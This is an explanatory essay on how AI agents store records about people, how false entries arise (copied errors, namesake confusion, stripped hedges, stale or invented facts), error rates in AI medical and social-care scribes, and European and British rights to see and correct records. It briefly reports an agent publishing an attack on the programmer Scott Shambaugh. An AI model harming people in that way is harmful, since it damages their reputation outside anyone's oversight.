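# How people can inspect and correct what AI agents record about them

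## What do AI agents record about people, and what does it mean to contest a record?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as search, email or a database. For example, an agent can find and buy an airline ticket with very little direction (Frazier and Joseph, 2025, *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*). An agent's user is the person or organisation it works for. Many users are private individuals, but employers, landlords and public offices can also be users.

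Many agents discard everything they have gathered when a task ends, but a growing number keep some of it. Agent memory is the information that an agent stores and can retrieve in later sessions. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, points out that ChatGPT, Claude and open-source agents such as OpenClaw now carry preferences and past conversations from one session to the next.

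A record is any stored statement about a person, such as "prefers aisle seats" or "evicted in 2023", whether in a memory, a summary or a longer file. The affected person is the person the record describes, who may or may not be the user. The record keeper is the organisation or person responsible for the record. To contest a record is to dispute it and ask the record keeper to correct, complete or delete it, or mark it as disputed.

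### How an agent's memory works

The word "memory" is slightly misleading. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the language model inside an agent almost never changes when a user talks to it. Its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. Instead, the surrounding software saves notes and later adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from at a given moment.

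These notes typically sit in searchable storage, much like an ordinary customer database, so an engineer can find and correct a single entry. Correcting a single fact inside a trained model is harder.

Goel and colleagues describe four memory operations: storing, recalling, consolidating and deleting. Suppose a user mentions a gluten allergy. Storing means the agent writes a note about it. Months later, the user asks where to have dinner but does not mention gluten. Recalling means the software searches for related notes and puts them into the context. The search often compares embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, so a question about restaurants can turn up a note about an allergy. Consolidating means merging and summarising notes, so that a dozen about meals become one line, "eats gluten-free". Deleting means removing a note.

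Researchers do not agree on what to call the operations of agent memory. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), academic surveys tend to use formation, management and retrieval, while the memory system Hindsight uses retain, recall and reflect. Neither list has a separate name for deletion.

Each operation can fail differently. A false note may go unused for months, then influence the agent's actions when a search retrieves it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that an old summary can override newer evidence merely because the search ranks it higher. It adds that consolidation can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even when the summary still scores well on general tests of recall.

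Deleting a record can also cause harm. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later gets a lunch order with peanut sauce. Sometimes the right correction is to change the dates a record covers. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Chicago. She no longer wants restaurant tips for Delhi, but it remains true that she used to live there.

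Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving what agents store than on governing it. They call this set of works a scoped map rather than a census.

### Whom the records describe

Most discussion of agent memory concerns records about the user. Some of these records repeat what the user said, and others are inferences. Inferences can be unwelcome even when they are accurate. In an example from Frazier and Joseph, an agent might notice that its user goes to the pub after long days of meetings and begin to book a table, when the user is trying to drink less. Other people can also add records about the user. Frazier and Joseph ask what happens if a colleague or spouse adds an entry such as "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails" without Jonathan's knowledge.

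Agents also record people whom the user mentions. A user's email may discuss relatives, colleagues, doctors and neighbours, none of whom signed up to use the agent. The software can confuse these people with the user. In a hypothetical case from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system infers that the user is no longer allergic. A system can also make the reverse mistake and attribute the user's debts or illness to the friend, who is much less likely to find out.

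An agent may also compile a dossier, which is a set of records about one person meant to inform a judgement or an action. A landlord's agent may compile one on each applicant for a flat, and the job applicants suing in *Kistler v. Eightfold* allege that an AI hiring company did something similar to them. A dossier is entirely about one person, whereas a friend appears in a user's memory only incidentally.

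A person affected by an agent can be in one of three positions. She can be its user, or a bystander whom the agent describes while working on something else. The agent can also judge her or act against her on behalf of someone whose interests differ from hers. The programmer Scott Shambaugh was in this third position when an agent published an attack on him.

What a person can do about a record depends largely on her relationship to the agent. A user has an account and can at least ask the agent what it holds. Goel and colleagues treat a memory system as the custodian of its user's information, which should let the user inspect records, see where they came from, and have them corrected or deleted. This standard is attractive, but the system owes the duty only to its user. Their tests cover only memory held privately for a single user, not memory shared by several users or held by an organisation.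 A bystander usually does not know that the record exists. A rejected applicant may suspect that there is a dossier on her, but the organisation that holds it has little reason to help her find a mistake, because finding one could damage trust in the organisation or expose it to liability.

### The example of Dana

Dana is a hypothetical tenant. In 2023 her landlord at the time went to court to evict her, and the court dismissed the case, but two AI agents have recorded "evicted in 2023" about her. One is her own assistant, which helps her look for a flat and fills in application forms. The other is a screening agent for a landlord she has now applied to, which keeps the statement in a dossier on her.

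The words are identical, but her position differs with each agent. She is the first agent's user, while the second is judging her for someone else. If her brother's assistant had picked up the same statement from a family email, she would be a bystander to that exchange.

The error in her own assistant can hurt her even though she knows the truth. If an application form asks about past evictions, the assistant would answer "yes" on her behalf, and the landlord would have what looks like her own admission that the dossier is right.

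"Evicted in 2023" is based on a real case. A correct record would read something like "eviction case filed in 2023, dismissed", and some landlords might hold even that against her. Contesting a record makes it accurate, but not always favorable.

### Contesting a record and contesting a decision

Most academic work on contestability concerns decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest decisions made by AI, in addition to general regulation of AI systems. They model this right on due process, the principle that a person is owed a fair procedure before an authority acts against her. They classify possible designs on two axes, one from precise rules (such as a thirty-day deadline) to looser standards (such as a duty to answer in reasonable time), and the other from mostly procedural designs to those that give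 people substantive rights. The extremes of these axes yield four archetypes.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also define contestability in terms of decisions. They call a decision contestable if the person has information she can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked, and they count correcting it or rerunning the procedure as revoking it.

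A wrong record is one of several things that can spoil a decision. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists others: the system may have learned from bad data, its rules may misstate the law, an official may misread its output, and a probabilistic tool will produce some errors even when it is built and used correctly. An appeal against a decision can raise any of these problems, while contesting a record raises the narrower question of whether the statement is true, complete and up to date. A person can also contest a record before anyone has made a decision based on it. Dana, for example, could contest "evicted in 2023" before she applied for a flat.

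It might seem that a good enough appeal would make the narrower contest unnecessary. The trouble is that an appeal can be entirely fair and still fail, because everyone involved works from the same false input. The notation of Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, makes this easy to see. They write x for the true facts about a person and x̃ for the values on file. A model p̂ turns the values on file into a probability, which for a landlord might be the probability that the tenant will pay the rent. The landlord accepts the tenant if

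p̂(x̃) > τ

where τ is a threshold the landlord has chosen. The true facts x appear nowhere in this rule. A reviewer can check that the model is sound and the threshold reasonable, find nothing wrong with either, and confirm the refusal. Freiesleben and his co-authors conclude that a decision resting on false premises is unwarranted even if the tool that drew the inference is flawless.

Suppose Dana's landlord refuses anyone evicted in the past five years. She appeals, and a conscientious employee opens her file. The file is hers, but it wrongly lists an eviction in 2023. The rule is lawful and the landlord applies it to everybody, so the employee rejects the appeal. Nobody has been careless or biased, and a second appeal would go the same way. Landau and colleagues sensibly recommend that a government system give the same output for the same input when someone challenges a decision. This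 helps to show how the system reached its result, but if the input is still false, the system will repeat the error.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that, if the model is right, Dana has grounds to overturn the decision when she can prove the true values and those values would change the outcome. A landlord who still refused her would have to doubt the model he relies on. To contest the record, she only has to prove the true values. Her income might be too low for this flat anyway, in which case she would lose the appeal even though she was right about the record. Correcting the record could still matter, because the next landlord may care less about income.

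Explanations do little to expose such errors. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because wrong or outdated figures in her file show too much debt for her income. Banks can explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. If the bank tells Aisha that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure would have secured the loan, she can work out that her true ratio is already below it and so find the error. But many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and she would learn nothing about the mistake from one about her savings.

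Their remedy is simple: show Aisha the record, ask her whether it is right, and run the application again if it is not. They think this guarantees that any error will come to light, which seems too strong. People overlook mistakes even in details they typed in themselves, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, and Aisha may not know her exact balance on an old loan. Still, the person concerned can easily spot some errors that no one else can see. Dana, for example, would quickly notice that the court judgment in her record was against a stranger with the same name.

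Court cases weakly suggest that seeing the evidence helps people contest algorithmic decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about such decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000, so quietly getting a file corrected would not count. Eleven cases are very few, and a single researcher coded the whole collection. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to obtain evidence, and Stewart does not claim that access caused the success.

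Stewart's list of five ways contesting fails is more useful here. A person may get no explanation, an explanation but no evidence to test it, evidence but nowhere to take it, or a hearing without clear standards. In the fifth case, she wins but nothing changes, as when a bureau admits an error but does not update the record. Similarly, the landlord may believe Dana and let her have the flat, but leave "evicted in 2023" in the dossier for the agent to recall next time.

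### The 1973 report

The demand to see and correct the record itself is much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had a committee study how computers were affecting the files organisations keep on people. The physician Frances Grommers chaired it until January 1973, and Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation was chairman when it reported. Most members, who included the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, felt no great urgency at first but changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses. HEW published the committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in 1973.

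The committee concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. It proposed a federal code of fair information practice, with criminal penalties, built on five principles. No system of personal records should exist in secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organisation uses it, to stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and to correct or amend the record. The organisation must make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use.

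The committee also discussed the public's fear that someone would use Social Security numbers to compile dossiers from fragments scattered across many systems. It thought compiling them was harder than most laymen realised, but an agent that can search the web and read what it finds has removed much of the difficulty.

The principles come in roughly the order Dana would need them. She has to know that the landlord's dossier exists before she can ask to see it, and she has to see it before she can correct it. Only the last principle would help her if she never found out about the dossier, because it requires the landlord to check the statement before relying on it.

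## How do false statements about a person enter an agent's records?

The words "evicted in 2023" could have entered the landlord's dossier on Dana in several ways. The screening agent may have copied them correctly from a website that was wrong. It may also have attributed a case against another Dana to her, inferred an eviction from a sudden change of address, left the word "dismissed" out of a summary, or generated the claim without any source. The entry does not show which of these happened. If the website is wrong, Dana will need the court's order to prove it, but if the agent misread a correct page, she only has to point to the page.

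### A wrong source

An agent can copy a source perfectly and still record something false. Suppose a data company collects new eviction cases from the court register every week, lists them under the heading "Evictions", and never checks how they ended. Dana's landlord files a case against her in March 2023, and the company lists her. The court dismisses the case in May, but her entry stays on the list. Three years later the screening agent searches for her name, finds her under "Evictions" with the date 2023, and writes "evicted in 2023".

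A careful agent can record a false statement about a person even after checking a second web page. If several websites bought the same list, the agent will find the same mistake on all of them.

### Two people confused

The best counts of errors about people come from studies of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation or a social worker's visit and draft the official note. Most scribes are simpler than agents because they write one document and stop, but an agent may later read that document.

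*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. In 9.3% of the drafts they checked, they found that the scribe had wrongly included something that came up during the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

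AI scribes probably make more errors when more people are in the room. Of the 141 British GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of doctors who use scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were present.

One error in a record can also lead to another. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe using both video and audio got only 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, but nine of those errors were in dates of birth. Organisations use dates of birth to distinguish people with the same name, so a wrong date can cause a later system to attach an accurate record to the wrong person.

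Personal assistants store many details about people other than the user, which they could mistake for details about the user. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 memories from 766 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. About 5.8% of the memories identified someone else, such as a child, a colleague or an ex-partner. An AI model labelled the memories, and Garimella warns that the results need checking. The results also don't measure how often ChatGPT confuses these people with the user.

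### An inference stored as fact

One ChatGPT user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." The example comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what ChatGPT had recorded about 80 people.

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, used this right to get their ChatGPT histories, which they donated to researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The files show each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the researchers could match every memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

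To see who had started each memory, the researchers searched the messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 memories (4%) followed such a request, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally. Their search may have missed some requests, because the listed phrases are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Garimella used an AI model instead of a keyword search and found even fewer explicit requests (0.6%). ChatGPT clearly writes most of its memories unasked, and users who haven't asked for a memory have no particular reason to check it.

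The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the memories' contents. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing the more sensitive kinds that European law singles out, such as health information. These figures are rough because the model's labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. The 28% also looks too low, since the European definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would include nearly everything in a user's memory.

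About half of the memories (52%) described the user's state of mind, most often a wish, preference or goal. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Nobody can look up a person's state of mind, so the user's own word is usually the only evidence that such a memory is wrong.

On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history. The study reports this as 84% of the memories being "directly grounded" in what the user had said, but the figure measures only shared words. The average was 47% when the researchers looked only at the message that triggered the memory. The full history also included earlier memories, so an old note by ChatGPT could count as support for a new one.

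A record can be false even when all its words come from the source. If Dana tells her assistant "I had an eviction case in 2023, which the court dismissed", the record "eviction in 2023" uses only her words, but the court did not evict her.

Dash and colleagues also used a better test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It classified 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and agreed with its classifications about 94% of the time.

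A memory without support in the text may still be true, so the last two figures, which total 9%, are not the share of ChatGPT's memories that are wrong. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT recorded the user's name. The judge could not see the file, so it gave the memory the lowest rating, though the name may well have been correct. A memory that someone likes Nirvana is also probably true if they asked for similar bands.

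A memory can be false even when the conversation supports it well, because the user may have been joking, mistaken or writing fiction, or may have changed since. The researchers compared the memories with the conversations but did not ask participants whether the memories were accurate, so the share that is false could be higher or lower than 9%.

### A qualification lost in a summary

A summary has to leave things out, and it may drop a single word such as "dismissed". Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis trial, where doctors found them in 18% of the drafts. Many omissions only make a note less complete, but leaving out how a court case ended can make the rest of the sentence false.

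Omissions can also affect some groups more than others. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that language models summarising social care notes were more likely to leave out or play down women's needs than similar needs among men. A woman reading her own file might notice a missing detail, but she could not tell from that file alone that women's needs were omitted more often than men's.

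Memory software can also drop signs of doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into short, standalone facts. Kwon mentioned to them in passing that Alice, a fictional employee, had become an "admin", someone with extensive access to a computer system. In one version, the remark came between a complaint about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and mem0 recorded it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products wrote flat statements like this for all five wordings Kwon tried, but a system that stored the conversation verbatim kept the fact that a user had said it.

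None of these five remarks contains a word like "probably", although Kwon describes them as hedged. The products dropped the information that someone had merely mentioned the promotion. A small test of a third product, Zep, with twelve fictional people provides better evidence on real hedges. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it recorded statements beginning "rumor has it" as fact in eleven cases out of twelve.

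Kwon then tested how the wording affects an agent that decides on access requests. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it without deciding. Alice was a "viewer", the lowest level, but the agent's memory described her in various ways as an admin. The table shows how often five language models wrongly granted her requests.

| What the memory said | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
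| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% on all five models |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47% to 81% |
| The same, falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 81% on all five models |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68% to 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| Recorded as admin "but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the comparison between rows matters more. A confident statement had much the same effect whether it came from a user, came from an official system or had no stated source. Adding the word "probably" changed the effect a lot, while adding "reportedly" barely changed it.

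The effect can also harm the person described. When Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer without qualification, all three models in that test denied every request she was entitled to make. Dana's situation is closer to this one, because "Evicted in 2023" is also unqualified. Adding a note that it came from an unchecked website might do little to help her.

Even when the original words were stored verbatim, four of the five models granted 72% of the requests in the test, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated them instead. When Kwon also added an "unverified" label, the average share granted fell to 17%, compared with 37% to 38% for the two products that rewrite the original words. One model still granted 72% with the label.

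The label was unreliable in other tests too. In one test, two of the five models made as many wrong grants with the label as without it. The label could also do harm when the record was correct, and one model then escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided. A stronger instruction not to trust the record stopped the wrong grants, but only because the agent escalated everything. A landlord's agent might therefore ignore a "disputed" label on Dana's record, or set her application aside because of it.

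Changing the memory software's instructions worked better. When Kwon told it to keep any doubt the speaker had expressed, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted correctly on statements meant to be confident.

### A fact that has gone out of date

Some records are true when the agent stores them. "Dana is facing eviction" would have been accurate for two months in 2023.

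Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem with conversations in which Alice had been an admin but later became a viewer. If the user mentioned the change in the same conversation, both products updated the record, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old record in all four conversations. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

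In an example record from LangMem, Alice "was promoted to admin last week". The record will still read "last week" in a year, when that will be false. The version in mem0 had an approximate date, so a reader could at least ask whether it was still true.

Adding a second source worked. When Kwon gave the agent a directory with Alice's current access level, all three models tested decided every request correctly, without escalating any. Kwon designed the directory to always be right. For Dana, the equivalent is the court register, and another website with the same outdated list would be useless.

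These experiments show how such errors can happen, but not how often. Kwon invented all the scenarios, most of them about access to a computer system, and used four to fifteen per test. The models ran on a setting that makes their answers repeatable, so the percentages describe only these scenarios. In most tests the agent had only the record to go on, and some organisations might want an agent to act on a stored access level. Stronger models may do better. GPT-5.4, the most capable model Kwon tried, granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay.

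### An invented detail

Language models sometimes write things that have no source. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent updating its memory added a statement about a man named John W. Ingram. The statement was in neither the text the agent was reading nor its earlier memory.

In the Davis trial, doctors found invented information in 11.5% of the drafts they checked. The errors they reported included false statements that one patient had diabetes and that another was on methadone. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

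The doctors were supposed to correct these drafts. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% went through unchanged. That isn't alarming in itself, since the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they checked. However, they had volunteered to try the scribe and were judging notes on their own patients from memory, so they may have missed some errors.

In 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. All 20 made at least one error in simulated visits, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed important details about mental health. These figures count scribes rather than notes, so they don't show how often errors occur.

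Will Falk, a health technology consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit had judged tools from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The first point is fair and also applies to the Davis trial. The second depends on how well clinicians review. In the British survey, 44% of the GPs said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, though about half of all respondents considered the errors insignificant or minor.

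Other studies report that scribes invent things at rates of only 1% to 3%. *Beyond human ears* points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies, so their rates are hard to compare.

Social work has no comparable counts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the results in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One social worker found that an AI draft included signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and removed them before the note reached the council's system. Other records named the wrong people. The social workers were confident they caught such errors in their own notes, but some had seen what looked like AI errors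 in colleagues' notes.

Nobody knows how common these errors are, because councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that some social workers spend minutes checking a note and others spend hours. Parker adds that AI notes might still be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better, but this is hard to judge without a comparison.

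One retelling of the Institute's findings also left out a qualification. CARE (2026), a British charity, wrote that false warnings of suicidal thoughts "have been reported in official records", but in the case Bruff described, the social worker caught the error before it reached the record. Omitting this changes the story much as omitting "dismissed" changes Dana's.

### Whether the person could see the note

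Patients in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia can often read their clinicians' notes, according to *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, and American federal rules now support this access. A patient in the Davis trial could probably have read the finished note, though not the draft, and would have noticed a false diagnosis of diabetes. The researchers did not ask patients to check the notes, so their figures leave out errors that only a patient would have spotted. The Ontario tests had no real patients to ask. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* reports that even patients who spot an error may hesitate to dispute it for fear of seeming difficult.

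In social care, people may not see the notes about them until much later. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said at the CELCIS webinar that adults come back and ask for their childhood files. He believes AI transcription has made these files more detailed and accurate, and his staff must edit every note. But if a false sentence gets through, the child it describes may not read it until adulthood, and social workers may have relied on it for years by then.

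## What do European and British law require when an agent's record is wrong?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people in the European Union demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. It has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both versions exempt purely personal or household use, but they cover a company that lets flats or hires staff.

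The GDPR calls the record keeper the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Using an agent does not change who the controller is. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors, but they remain responsible for how they use people's data.

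### From finding the record to correcting it

Suppose Dana lives in the EU and has applied to a company that lets flats. The company's screening agent has gathered data about her from other sources, so under Article 14 the company has to tell her, normally within a month. If it uses the data to contact her, it has to tell her in its first message. It must also name the source. The company is excused if telling her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. That exception might cover a bystander mentioned in somebody's email, but hardly an applicant whose address the company has.

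If no notice arrives, Dana can ask the company whether it holds data about her. Under Article 15, the company has to answer and give her a copy of any data it holds. It also has to tell her why it holds the data, who has received them, how long it expects to keep them, and what information is available about their source.

The word "available" could be a problem, because if the agent kept no note of where it found "evicted in 2023", the company may have nothing to disclose. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), France's regulator, the CNIL, tells AI developers that collect training data from websites to keep the address of each page, so that they can pass it on to anyone who asks. The advice does not deal with companies whose agents collect web pages about one named applicant, though it would be odd to expect less of them.

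The company has one month to act on a request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it has a month to tell Dana why and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. It cannot charge her unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, which the company would have to prove. It may ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, and someone who shares a name with another tenant should expect this.

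A month is quick for a large organisation, but by then a tenant will have missed out on a sought-after flat. Getting a copy of the record and then having the record corrected could take two months, even if the company met every deadline.

Article 5(1)(d) requires record keepers to take every reasonable step to keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whether or not anyone complains, so Dana should not have needed to ask. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, call this principle "the crocodile of data protection" because it has barely changed since the 1970s. They explain that data only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. A sequenced genome used to identify someone, for example, can contain a few tiny errors and still meet the standard. They suggest weighing the harm an error could do against the effort needed to prevent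 it. On that test, looking up a case in the court register before refusing someone a home seems a modest requirement.

Once Dana has found the error, she can use Article 16. If the dossier reads "evicted in 2023", the entry is false and she can have it corrected. If it reads "eviction case filed in 2023", the entry is true but leaves out the dismissal, so she can have it completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own.

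Article 16 mentions supplementary statements only for incomplete data, so it does not expressly entitle someone whose challenge to a record's accuracy fails to attach her own account. An agent might also ignore such a statement, as some models did with Kwon's labels.

British law may give people slightly broader rights. The ICO points out that the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A record that mentions an eviction case but not its dismissal is arguably misleading, so a British tenant might be able to have it rectified as well as completed.

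While the company checks the facts, Dana can ask it to stop using the record. Under Article 18, it can keep storing the disputed data but can use them only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for reasons of important public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. In an agent's memory, this presumably means keeping the entry out of search results altogether, because a note that reaches the model's context is already in use. Article 18 does not require the company to hold the flat for her, and a landlord who cannot use part of an applicant's file may choose someone else.

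After the company corrects the record, Article 19 requires it to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The article also lets Dana ask who those recipients are. The CNIL suggests that organisations sharing training data should log who downloads it and require recipients by contract to pass corrections on.

The company does not have to report the error to the website where its agent found it. The next landlord's agent may therefore find it there again, and Dana would have to send the data company behind the website a separate request. She may also be able to have the whole dossier deleted under Article 17 once the landlord no longer needs it, for example after letting the flat to someone else.

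### Who has to prove that a record is wrong?

Article 16 does not state who must prove what. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, partly answered that question in a case about a refugee known as VP.

Hungary granted VP, an Iranian, refugee status in 2014 because VP was transgender. Certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female anyway. In 2022 VP used the same certificates to request a correction. The authority refused because VP had not provided proof of surgery (CJEU press release, *GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025).

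In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled for VP, a transgender man who had asked Hungary's asylum authority to correct the gender in its records. An authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that a record is inaccurate, if it is reasonable to expect the person to provide it. A medical certificate could be enough, and the authority may never demand proof of gender reassignment surgery.

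The authority had also made up the requirement itself. A state can restrict the right to rectification only through legislation, according to the extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025). A housing office that invented its own strict standard of proof for correcting its agent's records would probably face the same objection.

The ruling covers gender identity in public registers, but its approach to evidence seems to apply more widely. Dana could reasonably be expected to provide the court order dismissing her case, and that order should be sufficient evidence.

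Article 24 of the GDPR also requires the record keeper to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) emphasises this duty in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). A company that cannot show where its agent got "evicted in 2023" has a weak basis for insisting that the entry is correct. This matters most to someone who has never been to court, because no document certifies that a person has never been evicted.

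### Can an opinion be inaccurate?

Dossiers also contain judgements, such as "unreliable tenant" or a risk score of 72 out of 100. Lawyers disagree about whether the accuracy principle applies to these judgements.

Tobias Herbst, a German legal scholar, is among those who think an opinion cannot be accurate or inaccurate. In Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary, the argument is that an opinion depends on interpretation and does not describe an objective reality.

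Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius disagree. They define an opinion as the new, probable facts that a person or a program produces by applying an "interpretative framework" to existing facts about someone. Both sides can accept that the underlying facts must be accurate, so the dispute is about the framework. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that some frameworks are plainly more reliable than others. People rightly trust a doctor's diagnosis more than a layperson's, and would not trust a diagnosis of broken ribs based on smell. Courts already judge methods this way in medical negligence cases, and a regulator could similarly ask whether a method of judging tenants is accurate enough for its purpose.

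Herbst counts almost everything an algorithm infers about a person as an opinion. If Herbst is right, people could correct the facts an agent starts from but almost none of its conclusions, however bad its method.

One objection to Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's view is that it might restrict free speech. The European Court of Human Rights has protected a Polish councillor who accused his colleagues of money laundering without proving it. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that the accuracy required depends on the context, so political speech can have a wide margin of error. This seems a good answer, and there is much less reason to allow the same margin for a landlord's private score of an applicant.

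The CJEU decided a closely related question in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), under the law that preceded the GDPR. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held on him. It sent him some documents but withheld his exam script. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. The right to rectification therefore applied to them.

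However, Nowak could not use the right to rectification to improve his wrong answers. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, and the purpose of the answers was to show what he knew on the day, including his mistakes. The court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute had mixed up his script with another candidate's, lost some of his pages, or kept comments that did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. Mixing up the scripts is like attributing a namesake's court case to Dana.

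Both sides can use this last example. The court asked whether the comments matched the examiner's evaluation and did not suggest that Nowak could have the evaluation itself corrected. That favours Herbst, because by that test a risk score of 72 is accurate if the agent calculated 72. But the court also tied accuracy to purpose, and the landlord keeps the score to predict whether Dana will pay the rent. A score from a worthless method fails that purpose, even if the dossier reproduces it exactly.

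*Deldits* gives the broader view some support. The court did not treat gender identity as too subjective to record accurately, and it accepted that a psychiatric diagnosis, which is an expert's opinion, could be sufficient evidence. By analogy, people should be able to correct records about their own state of mind, such as a ChatGPT memory of a wish or a fear. But VP was correcting an entry about VP's own identity, so the case is weaker support for a right to overturn a prediction made by someone else.

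By contrast, the British definition covers only matters of fact. In *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, Häuselmann (2024) identifies 55 legal problems that AI raises and selects six for closer study. One of the six concerns the standard for verifying data that someone wants rectified. Häuselmann thinks legislators may have to redraft the right to rectification to solve it.

Even on the narrow view, if the score of 72 rests on a false eviction, Dana can have the eviction corrected and ask the company to recalculate the score. She can also argue that the dossier must present an inference as an inference. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss *Khelili v. Switzerland*, in which police found a woman's business cards, inferred that she was a prostitute, and labelled her as one in their records. Anyone who saw only the label would take it for a fact. An agent creates the same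 problem when it infers an eviction from a sudden change of address and records only "evicted in 2023".

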